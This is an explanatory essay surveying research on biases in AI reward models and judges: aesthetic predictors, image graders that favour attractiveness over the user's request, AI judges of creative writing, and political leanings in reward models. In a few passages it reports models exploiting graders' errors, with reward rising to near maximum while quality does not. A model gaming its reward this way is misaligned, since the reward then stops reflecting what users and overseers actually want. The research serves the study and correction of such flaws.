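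The user's purpose settles some of these cases. Someone who asks what residents think should learn that 95 percent want to keep the library, and someone who asks for the best argument for closing it should get that argument every time. Open requests, where the user has left the choice to the model, remain difficult.

Dai and Xiao argue that developers should keep conflicting measures of neutrality instead of settling on one, because each reflects what some group of people means by the word. That is good advice for a published evaluation, which can report five numbers side by side. They also recommend training on conflicting measures together, but training needs a single reward, so someone has to choose how to weight each measure. With β at 0.1, changing those weights by a few tenths of a point can determine which essay the model writes.

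## What image evaluators count as beautiful

A grader can influence an image generator before reward training starts if it is used to select the pictures the generator learns from. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor was used this way for the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI. LAION, a non-profit founded in 2021 by the German schoolteacher Christoph Schuhmann, had collected links to 5.86 billion captioned pictures on the web. Schuhmann's predictor predicts, on a scale from 1 to 10, how much people would like a picture. LAION released a separate dataset of the about 1.2 billion pictures that had English captions and scored at least 4.5, and Stability AI trained on it.

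Other researchers often fine-tune generators on a stricter subset, the roughly 625,000 pictures that scored 6.5 or more. At least one group has judged how good a generator's pictures look by the share that score above 6.5. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) tested which pictures the predictor scores highly. They also used public files and an obscure video to work out how Schuhmann had made it.

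### Whose ratings the predictor learned from

The predictor is a small network on top of CLIP, a model that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers. It learned from 428,632 rated pictures. About 60 percent were photographs from DPChallenge, an English-language contest site, with an average of 210 votes each. Another 34 percent were AI-generated pictures rated by volunteer AI enthusiasts, the 50 most active of whom supplied 87.4 percent of those ratings. The remaining 6 percent were rated by 18 volunteers and were meant to teach the predictor about lettering in pictures. In both volunteer sets, the typical picture had a single rating.

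Schuhmann chose the network's design by looking at its results and weighted the three sets according to what he called his "subjective taste". He also invited others to improve on his work. By January 2026, LAION had not released a replacement.

The contest votes are also flawed, because voters judged how well each photograph suited a theme. The researchers who first collected the votes found that photographs on themes such as fear got lower scores, and that the photographs voters disagreed about most tended to be unconventional. Schuhmann trained the predictor on each photograph's average vote, which reflects the lower scores for themes such as fear but not how much voters disagreed.

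### The predictor in the museum

Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia whose collection is mostly Western art from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. These are some of the results:

| Group | Pictures | Median score | 6 or more | 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met: European paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
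| Met: Asian art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
| Met: European sculpture and decorative arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Met: Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Met: Islamic art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
| Met: Greek and Roman art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |
| WikiArt: Impressionism | 13,060 | 5.89 | 4,898 | 646 |
| WikiArt: Cubism | 2,235 | 5.50 | 210 | 12 |
| WikiArt: abstract paintings | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0 | 0 |
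| WikiArt: Edouard Cortès | 214 | 7.09 | 214 | 208 |
| WikiArt: Pablo Picasso | 762 | 5.51 | 65 | 1 |

Taylor and colleagues argue that the predictor judges art by white, Western tastes. The museum figures support this only in part, because they don't separate a work's origin from its type. European sculpture and decorative arts have almost the same median score as the department that covers Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Photographs of objects seem to score badly wherever the objects were made, and Taylor and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the gap. Flat pictures provide better evidence. No Chinese or Indian painting in the museum reached 6.5, and every work that did was by a Western or Japanese artist, including 55 prints by Hokusai and Hiroshige.

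The WikiArt results are easier to interpret because nearly everything in the collection is a painting or a print. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39 percent of the collection and 73 percent of the pictures that scored 6.5 or higher. Roughly one in six of those high-scoring pictures is by Cortès or Antoine Blanchard, two French painters of city streets. None of the 479 works by Salvador Dalí or the 107 by Andy Warhol scored that high.

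The predictor gave Impressionism high scores. Holmes doubted in *Bleistein* that Manet's paintings would have been sure of copyright protection when people first saw them. But the people who rated the predictor's training pictures had grown up with Impressionism as a familiar style, so these scores give no reason to expect that the predictor would score a new style fairly.

Schuhmann trained the predictor to estimate how much people would like a picture, not to rank art, and most people would probably rather hang a Cortès than a Cubist Picasso. This is a fair defence of the tool against the audit, but a weaker defence of how people use it. A developer who filters pictures by the score, or reports it as a measure of a generator's quality, treats predicted popularity as worth. The score also reflects the tastes of a narrow public, mostly contest photographers and about 300 AI enthusiasts.

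The counts at 6.5 can also make the filter look harsher than it was. The 1.2 billion pictures only had to reach 4.5. Judging by the medians, more than half of the Islamic art and the abstract paintings would pass at that level, while more than half of the Greek and Roman art would fail. A developer who fine-tunes on the strict subset gets a much narrower selection than one who trains on the large dataset.

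### Women, men and missing captions

Taylor and colleagues also compared the captions in the strict subset with those in the full 1.2 billion. For each term, they calculated its pointwise mutual information with the subset:

PMI = log [ P(term and score ≥ 6.5) / (P(term) · P(score ≥ 6.5)) ]

If a word appears in 2 percent of all captions and 4 percent of captions in the subset, the fraction is 2 and the PMI is positive. A negative PMI means that the word appears less often in the captions of high-scoring pictures than in captions overall.

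Of all the identity terms tested, "woman" or "women" had the highest PMI and appeared in the most captions in the subset, 15,706. Terms for men and for LGBTQ+ people appeared in the subset less often than chance would predict. The subset had 102 captions with "gay" or "gays", 20 with "lesbian", 9 with "transgender", 2 with "bisexual" and none with "non-binary". Captions that mentioned Christians, Hindus or Buddhists were more likely than chance to be in the subset, and those that mentioned Jews or Muslims were less likely.

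Captions are a crude guide to what a picture shows. "White" and "Latino" have the same PMI, −0.95, but "white" appears in 9,617 captions in the subset and "Latino" and its variants in 26. "White" can also describe a shirt or a wall rather than a person. The predictor never reads the captions, so it must be responding to something in the pictures, but we can't tell from the audit what that is.

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) found little sign that the LAION predictor rewards attractive faces. They used software to alter one feature at a time in photographs of faces, such as hair colour or attractiveness, and checked how each change affected the scores. The LAION predictor showed no clear pattern, and its strongest correlation was with blond hair, at 0.37. By contrast, attractiveness was the strongest correlate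 for four of the five graders trained on people's choices between pictures, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.68.

Those graders can do more damage when software uses them to improve a picture than when it uses them as a filter. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) started with ordinary prompts, such as a person holding a cellphone, and adjusted the generator's random starting point to raise the score. They didn't ask for sexual content or a change of race. With a grader called PickScore, the share of pictures that a classifier marked as sexual or otherwise unsafe for work rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. With two other graders, ImageReward and HPS, more than 80 percent of the pictures of Black people became pictures that a classifier labelled as white.

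### Asking for an ugly picture

The LAION predictor's only input is the picture, so it can't distinguish a requested blur from a mistake. PickScore, ImageReward and the HPS series also take the request as input, so they could in principle give an ugly picture a high score when the user wants one. *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do.

The researchers took 300 ordinary picture captions and 12 aesthetic dimensions, including clarity, lighting, colour, realism of detail and emotion. For each caption, they picked two to four dimensions at random and had a language model rewrite the caption to ask for qualities that people usually consider bad on those dimensions, such as murky light or clashing colours. Ten image generators then made one picture from each original caption and one from each rewritten version.

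A generator succeeded if an AI judge decided that its second picture fit the rewritten request better than its first. Google's Nano Banana succeeded 99 percent of the time. Flux Dev, an openly available generator, succeeded 56 percent of the time, and DanceFlux, a version of it trained further on an aesthetic reward, 36.3 percent. SDXL succeeded 71.7 percent of the time, and Playground, a version tuned for beauty, 58 percent. In a third family, training on PickScore barely changed the success rate, which went from 70.7 to 68.7 percent.

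Guo and colleagues also measured how conventionally attractive the pictures that were meant to be ugly were, by scoring them against the original captions with a grader called HPSv3. All three aesthetically tuned generators made prettier pictures than their base models, with effect sizes of 0.81 for DanceFlux, 0.70 for the PickScore version and 0.59 for Playground, where 0 means no consistent difference. A separate judge that did not see the captions gave 0.72, 0.45 and 0.35. The PickScore version usually still met the request, even though its pictures were prettier. Flux Krea, which one team tuned to its own stated taste, succeeded 78.3 percent of the time, so training on a taste doesn't have to make a generator worse at following requests. However, Flux Krea started from a rawer model than Flux Dev, so the comparison isn't clean.

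The graders' results varied almost as widely. Guo and colleagues gave each grader the rewritten request and both pictures. HPSv3 scored the picture that fit the request higher in 38.1 percent of pairs, HPSv2.1 in 56.5 percent, ImageReward in 76.2 percent and PickScore in 85.1 percent. CLIP, which has learned to match pictures with text but not to predict preferences, did so in 91.3 percent. Several of the graders are modified versions of CLIP, so Guo and colleagues attribute the errors to the preference training rather than to the difficulty of the requests.

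The paper's other statistics imply that the ugly picture was the right answer in about nine pairs out of ten, so always choosing the uglier picture would have beaten PickScore's percentage. On a measure unaffected by this imbalance, where guessing gives 0.5, CLIP scored 0.81, PickScore 0.71 and HPSv3 0.39. CLIP still leads, but its 91 percent overstates how well it matches pictures to requests. HPSv3 does badly on both measures, and it gave the prettier picture the higher score, against the request, in more than half of all pairs.

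Suppose a grader adds points for general appeal to points for fitting the request. If the prettier of two pictures leads by 3 on appeal and trails by 2 on fit, it wins by 1, even though it isn't what the user asked for. A model trained on these scores would learn to ignore such requests.

### Can a trained judge settle this?

The judge in the study of ugly pictures was a trained model that had also written the requests, and its standard for "murky" may have differed from people's. Guo and colleagues checked it against 18 people who rated 40 examples between them. It agreed with them 92 percent of the time excluding ties, or 85 percent when a tie counted as a failure. The check was small and left out pictures that might upset people, which probably removed some of the darker requests. Errors at that rate could easily reverse the order of two generators 2 points apart, but they could not explain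 the gap between 36 and 99 percent.

Another of their experiments depends less on the judge. They generated pictures of happy people and used Nano Banana to edit the faces to look angry, afraid or sad, changing as little else as possible. When the request described the negative emotion, the edited picture was the right answer by design. HPSv3 chose it 19 percent of the time for anger, 32 percent for fear and 44 percent for sadness. BLIP, another model that only matches pictures with text, chose it 96, 79 and 95 percent of the time.

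The scores for famous paintings are more striking but weaker as evidence. HPSv3 gave Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73, even with a request that named Fauvism, the movement the painting helped to start, while Nano Banana's pictures for the ordinary captions averaged 12.1. But HPSv3 learned from comparisons, so its scores for different requests aren't comparable. A fairer test would compare the Matisse with a polished AI picture made for the same request. Still, a developer who filters pictures by a fixed score would discard the Matisse. Guo and colleagues also scored about 10,000 real artworks, and some graders placed them below the output of early, crude image generators, but this too compares scores for different requests.

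Other teams using other methods have also found some evidence of the problem. Mannering and colleagues gave an image generator called PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and then adjusted its starting point to raise the HPSv2.1 score. A separate model rated the faces' attractiveness at 0.15 out of 1 before the adjustment and 0.87 after. HPSv2.1 was given the prompt throughout, but its score rose as the pictures stopped matching it.

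They traced part of this to the voters. In their study, 47 people ranked sets of four faces after being told that AI had made all of them, though half were real photographs. Even between two real photographs, people tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher. They did so even when asked to judge image quality, though less than when asked for their aesthetic preference. This is a further problem for the defence that a grader only predicts average appeal, because some of the votes it learned from were about the person in the picture rather than the picture itself.

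### A popular default

The best defence of these graders is that a popular style is a reasonable default. The generator has to choose some style, and someone who asks only for a picture of a street will probably be happier with a scene like Cortès's than with smears of paint. On this view, general appeal should decide only what the user hasn't specified.

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) came close to building such a system in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. They work at Arena, a site where people vote between pictures from two unnamed generators, and trained a reward model on about 5 million of those votes. Even with some checks on the request, training a generator with this reward model pushed it towards photorealism when the prompt asked for something else. For one prompt that named the storybook illustrator Elsa Beskow, the original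 generator had kept her style, but the trained one drifted towards a photograph.

Their remedy has several parts. A checklist of yes-or-no questions tests whether the picture contains what the user asked for. A penalty for unrequested additions applies only when the prompt is strict, because someone who asks for a country road in an Impressionist style may be glad of some flowers. A third part is a veto on the preference score z:

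z_new = z − v · max(z, 0)

Here v is 1 if a detector finds a known fault, such as photorealism in a picture meant to be a cartoon, and 0 otherwise. A photorealistic "cartoon" with a preference score of 1.5 drops to 0, while one with −0.5 stays at −0.5. A picture with no fault gets no bonus, so the generator can't earn points just by passing the detector's check. When Ban and colleagues tried adding such a bonus, the results were clearly worse.

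An AI judge compared each trained generator's pictures with the original model's. Training on preference alone won 50.7 percent of the comparisons, which is hardly an improvement. Training on the checklist alone won 36.6 percent, because the pictures contained the right things but lost detail and scenery. Training on both won 58.9 percent, and adding the penalty for extras on strict prompts raised this to 64.2 percent. Adding the veto left the win rate about the same, at 63.5 percent, but that version won more often on fidelity and clean lettering. A blend of the models with and without the veto gained 69 points on Arena's human-voted leaderboard.

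The checklist result shows the risk of having a grader score fidelity and ignore beauty. Most requests leave a lot open, and a generator trained only to satisfy the stated part can get worse at the rest. Scoring general appeal is useful for what the request leaves open, and Nano Banana's 99 percent shows that a generator can make attractive pictures by default and still make ugly ones on request. The conflict Guo and colleagues found is a fault in how particular graders weigh beauty against fidelity, and developers can fix much of it.

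However, overrides only help users who know what to ask for. Someone who would love a Dadaist collage but has never heard of Dada will still get the kind of image the voters preferred. The fixes also depend on a program recognising when a request is strict, and it disagreed with two of the researchers on about one in ten of the 400 prompts they labelled by hand.

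## Whether AI evaluators can recognise good writing

A grader that ranks Cortès above Picasso may correctly predict what most people like. Researchers studying writing have asked whether graders give higher ratings to the texts that trained readers prefer. A grader can do well on many tests just by detecting errors and ignored instructions, so a test of literary judgement has to remove those clues.

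*Beyond Correctness* tries to do this with WritingPreferenceBench, which contains 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. Two creative-writing instructors outlined requests in 51 categories, from poems and fairy tales to advertising copy, and 20 language models each wrote five answers to every request. An automatic filter removed about 15 percent of the answers for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the request. Eleven trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, then scored answers from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative and fit to publish, 2 competent but predictable, and 1 formulaic. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart.

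The length check seems to have been loose. In English, the standard deviation of length is about 1,802 for the preferred texts and 593 for the rejected ones. These figures would be nearly equal if the two texts in each pair had nearly the same length. The difference in length within pairs must have a standard deviation of at least about 1,200, so a grader could gain or lose points by reacting to length.

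### What the averages hide

On average, the four scalar reward models picked the text that annotators preferred 52.7 percent of the time, and the fourteen AI judges did so 53.9 percent of the time. Chance is 50 percent, and *Beyond Correctness* concludes that neither group did better than that. But some individual graders' scores were clearly not due to chance. One scalar model, RM-Mistral-7B, was right on 62.6 percent of the 1,200 English pairs, where random choices would almost never reach 55 percent. OpenAI's o3 was right on only 42.0 percent of the Chinese pairs, which is too low to be chance, so it probably tended to prefer the texts that the annotators had rejected.

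This is clearest in the Chinese results. On fiction, all fourteen judges agreed with the annotators more often than not, 66 percent of the time on average and 80 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On promotional writing, such as slogans and blog posts, all fourteen agreed less than half the time, about 38 percent on average. The judges seem to share preferences about such writing that the annotators don't have. The overall Chinese average of 52 percent therefore combines agreement on some kinds of writing with disagreement on others.

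Some of the other genre scores are based on very few pairs. *Beyond Correctness* highlights a scalar model that scored 18.2 percent on Chinese poetry. Nearly all the scores for that genre are multiples of one eleventh, which implies that there were only 11 pairs of poems and the model got two right. English poetry seems to have had 25 pairs. Both sets are too small to show whether graders can judge poems.

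### One model's 81.8 percent

In *Beyond Correctness*, the three generative reward models that reason before choosing averaged about 67 percent in English and 62 percent in Chinese. The 81.8 percent that the paper reports for such models is one model's score in one language.

The results also appear to contain a copying error. Two unrelated scalar models, Nvidia's AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres and the same English average, although their Chinese scores differ. At least one of those rows is probably wrong, and both count towards the 52.7 percent average.

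Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, published new scores for two of the reasoning models on the English pairs:

| Grader | Kind | *Beyond Correctness* | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning reward model | 81.8 | 59.8 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reasoning reward model | 62.5 | – |
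| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Reasoning reward model | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Rubric-ARM | Rubric-based reward model | – | 63.2 |
| Rubric-RM | Rubric-based reward model | – | 60.3 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | AI judge | 68.7 | – |

The best model's score fell by 22 points. Xu and colleagues were promoting a rival grader, but a general difference in method is unlikely to explain the drop, because the score of the model's sibling hardly changed. The order of the texts may explain part of it. On a different test, Xu and colleagues found that reversing the order of the answers moved RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's score by 12 points. Until someone explains the drop, the 81.8 percent score is weak evidence that reasoning solves the problem.

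Rubric-ARM, their own grader, uses one model to write a rubric for the request and another to choose between two texts using that rubric. Training rewards both models when the choice matches the human preference. Rubric-ARM scores 63.2 percent, a small improvement on the earlier rubric-based model. If the lower figure for RM-R1 is right, Doubao-1.5-Pro, an ordinary AI judge, has the best English score in either paper. Doubao is made by ByteDance, whose researchers helped build the benchmark.

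### A test of consensus

Even a perfect score on WritingPreferenceBench wouldn't show that a grader can judge contested work, because the benchmark leaves out pairs that most of the annotators couldn't agree on, where differences of taste matter most. The annotators had also taken eight hours of training that included discussing their disagreements over 50 examples, so they had learned to judge more alike.

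Some of the remaining choices have little to do with taste. In the typical Chinese pair, one text scored 3 and the other 1, and the guidelines allowed a 1 for answering in the wrong language or using words like "quantum" outside science, which are failures of fidelity or craft. Such failures should make the test easier, so the evaluators' low scores are harder to excuse.

Under the selection rule, at least two of the three annotators agreed with the final label on every pair. The average annotator therefore agreed with it at least 67 percent of the time, which gives a rough human baseline. Most of the graders scored below 67 percent.

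### When 25 people rate the same answer

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) kept the disagreements between raters. They took 50 requests from Infinity-Chat, their collection of about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. For each request, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, which gave 18,750 ratings. For each request, 25 people also compared each of ten pairs of answers, which gave 12,500 comparisons.

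Jiang and colleagues then scored the same answers with six reward models, four AI judges and 56 language models. Each language model's score reflected how predictable the answer's text was to that model. They measured how well each set of scores correlated with the average human rating, first on all the answers, then on those that people had rated about equally good and those they had disagreed about. The correlations dropped substantially on both subsets, and they also dropped substantially for the comparisons.

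Some of this drop is inevitable. Suppose a grader's score is the average human rating plus an unrelated error. The correlation between the two is then

correlation = s / √(s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the average human ratings across answers and e is the standard deviation of the grader's errors. If both are 1, the correlation is about 0.71. If we keep only answers of similar quality, so that s falls to 0.3, the correlation falls to about 0.29, although the grader is exactly as accurate as before.

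Choosing answers that people disagree about narrows the range of average ratings too. Ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 average 3, so the average ratings of the most disputed answers cluster near the middle. The subsets were also small, with only 15 answers in the most disputed 2 percent of the 750.

For the comparisons, Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement as

D = 1 − (max(a, b) + t/2) / n

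where a and b are the numbers of people who preferred each answer, t is the number who called them similar, and n is the total. If everyone prefers the same answer, D is 0. If people split evenly, D is 0.5, the maximum. But D is also 0.5 if all 25 people agree that the answers are equally good. The "high disagreement" pairs can therefore include pairs that nobody could separate, a case that the Bradley–Terry model also fails to distinguish from an even split.

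The experiment shows that graders' scores are a poor guide to small differences in quality, and training can amplify even a slight gap in score. It doesn't establish that graders become less competent when people disagree, because the narrow range explains the low correlation.

A fairer test of competence would compare AI evaluators with people, since a narrow range makes the task harder for people too. Researchers could check how well one person's ratings predict the average of the other 24 on the same subset.

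### Newer judges

AI judges did only slightly better on WritingPreferenceBench in a 2026 study. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, gave 263 of the pairs, each in both orders, to eight AI judges, most of them newer than those in the original test. The judges averaged about 58 percent. The best, Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode, scored 63.9 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.7 percent. Giving the judges a rubric barely changed the average. Newer versions of several of these models have since come out and may do better.

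Many of the errors came from the order of the texts. When Chen and colleagues swapped the two texts, GPT-5.2 switched its preference to the other text on 46 percent of pairs, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on 62 percent. A judge that switches is right in one order and wrong in the other, which pulls its score towards 50 percent. The published figures imply that DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave a consistent verdict on about 100 pairs and was right on 72 of them. A developer could keep only those verdicts and treat the rest as abstentions. GPT-5.2 would still be unreliable under this approach, because it was consistent on about 142 pairs but right on only 78 of them.

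The wording of the question can also matter. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested small open models on very short stories. In a pilot, its check of the judges' competence worked when the question used the word "better" but failed when it used "creative". The paper also found that later training made the models' own stories more predictable but barely shifted their taste towards predictable writing when they judged.

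Most recent graders for fiction compare two stories instead of scoring one. *UniCreative* (2026) argues that a score such as 8 out of 10 is ambiguous without a fixed reference, and that comparisons are closer to how people judge. The two methods can give different results with the same judge. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 evaluate a small model before and after training on fiction. The average rubric score fell from 40.8 to 40.0 out of 100, but when Claude compared stories directly, it preferred the trained model's 59 percent of the time.

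### Screenwriters and professional annotators

Trained annotators may have different tastes from people who write for a living. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, tested AI graders on 500 pairs of story continuations labelled by professional screenwriters. Their own reasoning reward model, built at Alibaba, matched the screenwriters' labels on 68.3 percent of pairs, compared with 62.0 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet, 60.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.1 percent for a scalar reward model the same size as theirs.

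This is the best evidence here that special training helps a grader judge fiction, but the test probably leans towards craft, because Li and colleagues chose pairs that differed in qualities such as dialogue, pacing and plot coherence. The paper is also unclear about how much the grader learned from screenwriters. According to the main text, the training data included more than 4,000 pairs labelled by screenwriters and others on which several AI models agreed, but according to an appendix, the preferences came from machine annotations.

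The choice of readers can change which judge looks best. On WritingPreferenceBench's English pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro led a reasoning version of Claude 4 Sonnet by ten points. With the screenwriters, Gemini trailed Claude by two points, a gap small enough to be chance. The texts also differed, so the readers may not explain the change, but it is still a reason not to treat either score as a general measure of literary judgement.

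A grader that is right about two times in three can still improve a writing model, because unrelated errors tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons. Li and colleagues trained one story model with their reasoning grader and another with the scalar one, otherwise using the same method. People preferred the first model's stories, with a win rate of 62.7 percent.

An evaluator's errors don't cancel out when they are in the same direction, and the model being trained learns to exploit them. When Motwani and colleagues trained a small model against a fixed rubric, its reward rose almost to the maximum, but its stories did not consistently improve according to another AI judge. When they trained on a single criterion, such as character development, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined.

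To solve this, they had a frozen copy of the original model compare the stories, and added a new criterion every 100 steps. Three professional annotators later preferred the trained model's stories over the original's in 70.5 percent of comparisons. AI judges, using other prompts, preferred them between 59 and 74 percent of the time. The judges and the annotators therefore agreed about which model wrote better, which is easier than agreeing about individual stories. The original model was also a weak writer, with only 4 billion parameters.

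All three annotators agreed on 70.8 percent of the story pairs. On the rest, two of the three still agreed, so any two annotators agreed on about 81 percent of pairs on average. By this rough standard, even a grader that agrees with screenwriters 68.3 percent of the time falls well short of a second professional reader, though the stories were different.

Motwani and colleagues also found that the small model could pick out the better of its own stories. That result is less convincing, because GPT-5.2 decided which stories were better, and in Chen and colleagues' test GPT-5.2 agreed with trained readers only slightly more often than chance.

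### Is agreement evidence of taste?

The evidence so far suggests that AI graders are more reliable at telling which of two systems writes better on average than at choosing the better of two stories. They have agreed most closely with professional readers after special training on fiction, and when the stories differed in qualities that a screenwriter could name. There is too little evidence to judge how well they evaluate poetry. On Chinese promotional writing, their choices were consistent but usually the opposite of the annotators'.

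The answer depends partly on how closely the annotators resemble Hume's good critics. Annotators for WritingPreferenceBench were screened by having them critique sample texts and justify their opinions. Other tests rely on a broader public. LitBench takes its labels from Reddit, and *EnGRICH* (2026) uses it as one test of reasoning graders trained on critiques written by people. *Beyond Correctness* objects that Reddit votes also reflect popularity and when a story appeared. A grader could do well on LitBench by learning what Reddit users reward and still be poor at predicting what an editor would publish.

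Failure on these tests is more informative than success. If most trained readers find one story formulaic and another original, a grader that scores the formulaic one higher has probably failed to detect something. A grader that chooses correctly may have detected the originality, or it may have relied on another feature, such as length. If a grader disagreed with the annotators because, like Hume's wine tasters, it had detected something real that others missed, the test would count that as an error.

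Researchers could tell these cases apart by examining the grader's reasons. The screenwriters in Li and colleagues' study had to explain each choice, and the study's grader also writes an analysis before it chooses. Researchers could check whether the explanations and analyses cite the same lines of dialogue or the same plot hole, and whether a screenwriter who had missed a fault would agree that it was one after reading the grader's analysis.

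## Political leanings in reward models, and the demand for neutrality

Graders are easier to test for political bias than for literary taste, because researchers can write matching statements for two sides and compare the scores. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of short political statements. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. The researchers then scored every statement with three openly available reward models that other developers had trained on people's preferences. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The larger models leaned further left, but they also differed in training data and method, so size may not be the cause.

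The annotators' own politics could explain this. To check, Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models on facts instead of preferences. They used three sizes of the Pythia language model and four datasets: science questions, facts from Wikipedia, questions designed to draw out false answers, and simple true and false statements written by language models. The reward models learned to score true answers above false ones, but eleven of the twelve still gave left-leaning statements higher scores.

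Political content in the datasets probably doesn't explain the lean. Only about 2 percent of one dataset and less than 1 percent of the others touched on politics, and the researchers removed that material before training. Wording could also matter, for example if "not" were more common both in false statements and in right-leaning ones. But a simple model based only on runs of three words showed a similar lean on just one of the four datasets, the machine-written facts. Fulay and colleagues did not determine the cause.

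They also estimated the lean for each topic. Adding the paper's baseline coefficient to its adjustment for a topic gives the average score of right-leaning statements minus that of left-leaning ones, so a negative number means that the left scored higher:

| Topic | Models trained on preferences | Models trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Animal rights | −1.36 | −0.01 |
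| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The two columns use different scales, so only the signs and the rankings within each column can be compared. Taxation is the only topic here on which both kinds of model favoured the right, though the +0.13 is probably too small to rule out chance.

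The right-hand column doesn't fit well with the explanation that reward models lean left because they have learned facts that favour the left. If that were the reason, training on science should matter most for climate change, but the lean there is small. The lean is largest for labour unions, where much of the argument is about values, and it reverses for the death penalty. In the other column, animal rights shows almost the same lean as climate change, although people who disagree about animal rights mostly agree about the biology.

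The statements may be part of the problem, because a language model wrote both sides. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) quotes one of them, that LGBTQ+ people should have the same rights and protections as any other citizen, which many conservatives would agree with. A reward model that scores it highly may be responding to how widely people accept it.

Even so, a lean of this size could matter in training. If a left-leaning answer about immigration scored 0.35 higher than an otherwise equal answer, and the penalty weight β were 0.1, the fully trained model would write the left-leaning answer about 33 times as often.

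### Leanings from the base model

Christian and colleagues' "Love" and "Freedom" result suggests that some of this comes from the base model on which a reward model is built. They tested ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama, with 54 versions of a question about the greatest or the worst thing ever. They compared how the models ranked words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", and with communion, such as "love" and "friends". When the question was about the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower.

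The difference is moderate, because even the Llama-based "Freedom" models ranked more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring answers, on average 3.7 to 2.3. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

These values don't divide neatly into left and right. On a second list of words, the Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness higher, while the Gemma-based ones ranked care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Psychologists usually associate care and fairness with liberals and the other three with conservatives, so each family favored a mix of liberal and conservative values. A test that only measures whether a grader leans left would miss differences like these.

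Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings, to see whether preference data would remove the difference. In a run on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early, levelled off about a third of the way through and never closed. Across their experiments, the two became close only after roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. That number isn't a safe rule for other models, since reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. Another team had trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on more than 630,000 comparisons, using a method that preserves more of the original language model, and the two still differed strikingly.

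Training two reward models on enough of the same votes should close the gap between them, but it would not make either one neutral, because both may reflect the annotators' values.

### Where AI judges put the centre

In Khetan and Khetan's benchmark, language models role-play twenty dilemmas, such as a dispute over a union at work. Three AI judges rate the responses on ten political traits, and the ratings combine into a score from −100 (entirely right-wing) to +100 (entirely left-wing). Before relying on the judges, Khetan and Khetan tested them on three texts. On average, the clearly left-leaning text scored +50.1, the clearly right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one +15.5.

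If balance is at +15.5, Claude's average of 24.8 is about 9 points to the left of balance, not 25. Grok's average of −7.8 is about 23 points to the right, though the paper also gives Grok's score as −22.7 in one place. The other six models scored between about 26 and 39, so they are all still to the left.

The +15.5 may reflect the design of the scale rather than the judges' politics. Five of the ten traits count as liberal and five as conservative, and the scale appears to put openness and "nuanced pragmatism" on the liberal side and moral certainty on the conservative side. A balanced text is likely to be nuanced and to avoid certainty, so it would score left of center even if the judges rated it accurately. One balanced text is not enough to separate the effect of the judges' politics from that of the scale.

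*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) measured political bias without having to define a political centre. It described imaginary violations of international law, such as one country attacking another, and swapped the names of the countries. Seven language models answered both versions, and an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each pair of answers from 0 to 15 for how unequally they treated the two countries. All seven models were less even-handed about countries in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine, than about fictional countries and real ones with no recent conflict. The difference ranged from 0.5 to 2.1 points.

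To test whether the judge was biased towards particular countries, Abboud and colleagues hid the countries' names and had it score pairs again. The new scores agreed with the old ones at 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.99 when the judge repeated the task with the names visible. So seeing the names had very little effect on its scores.

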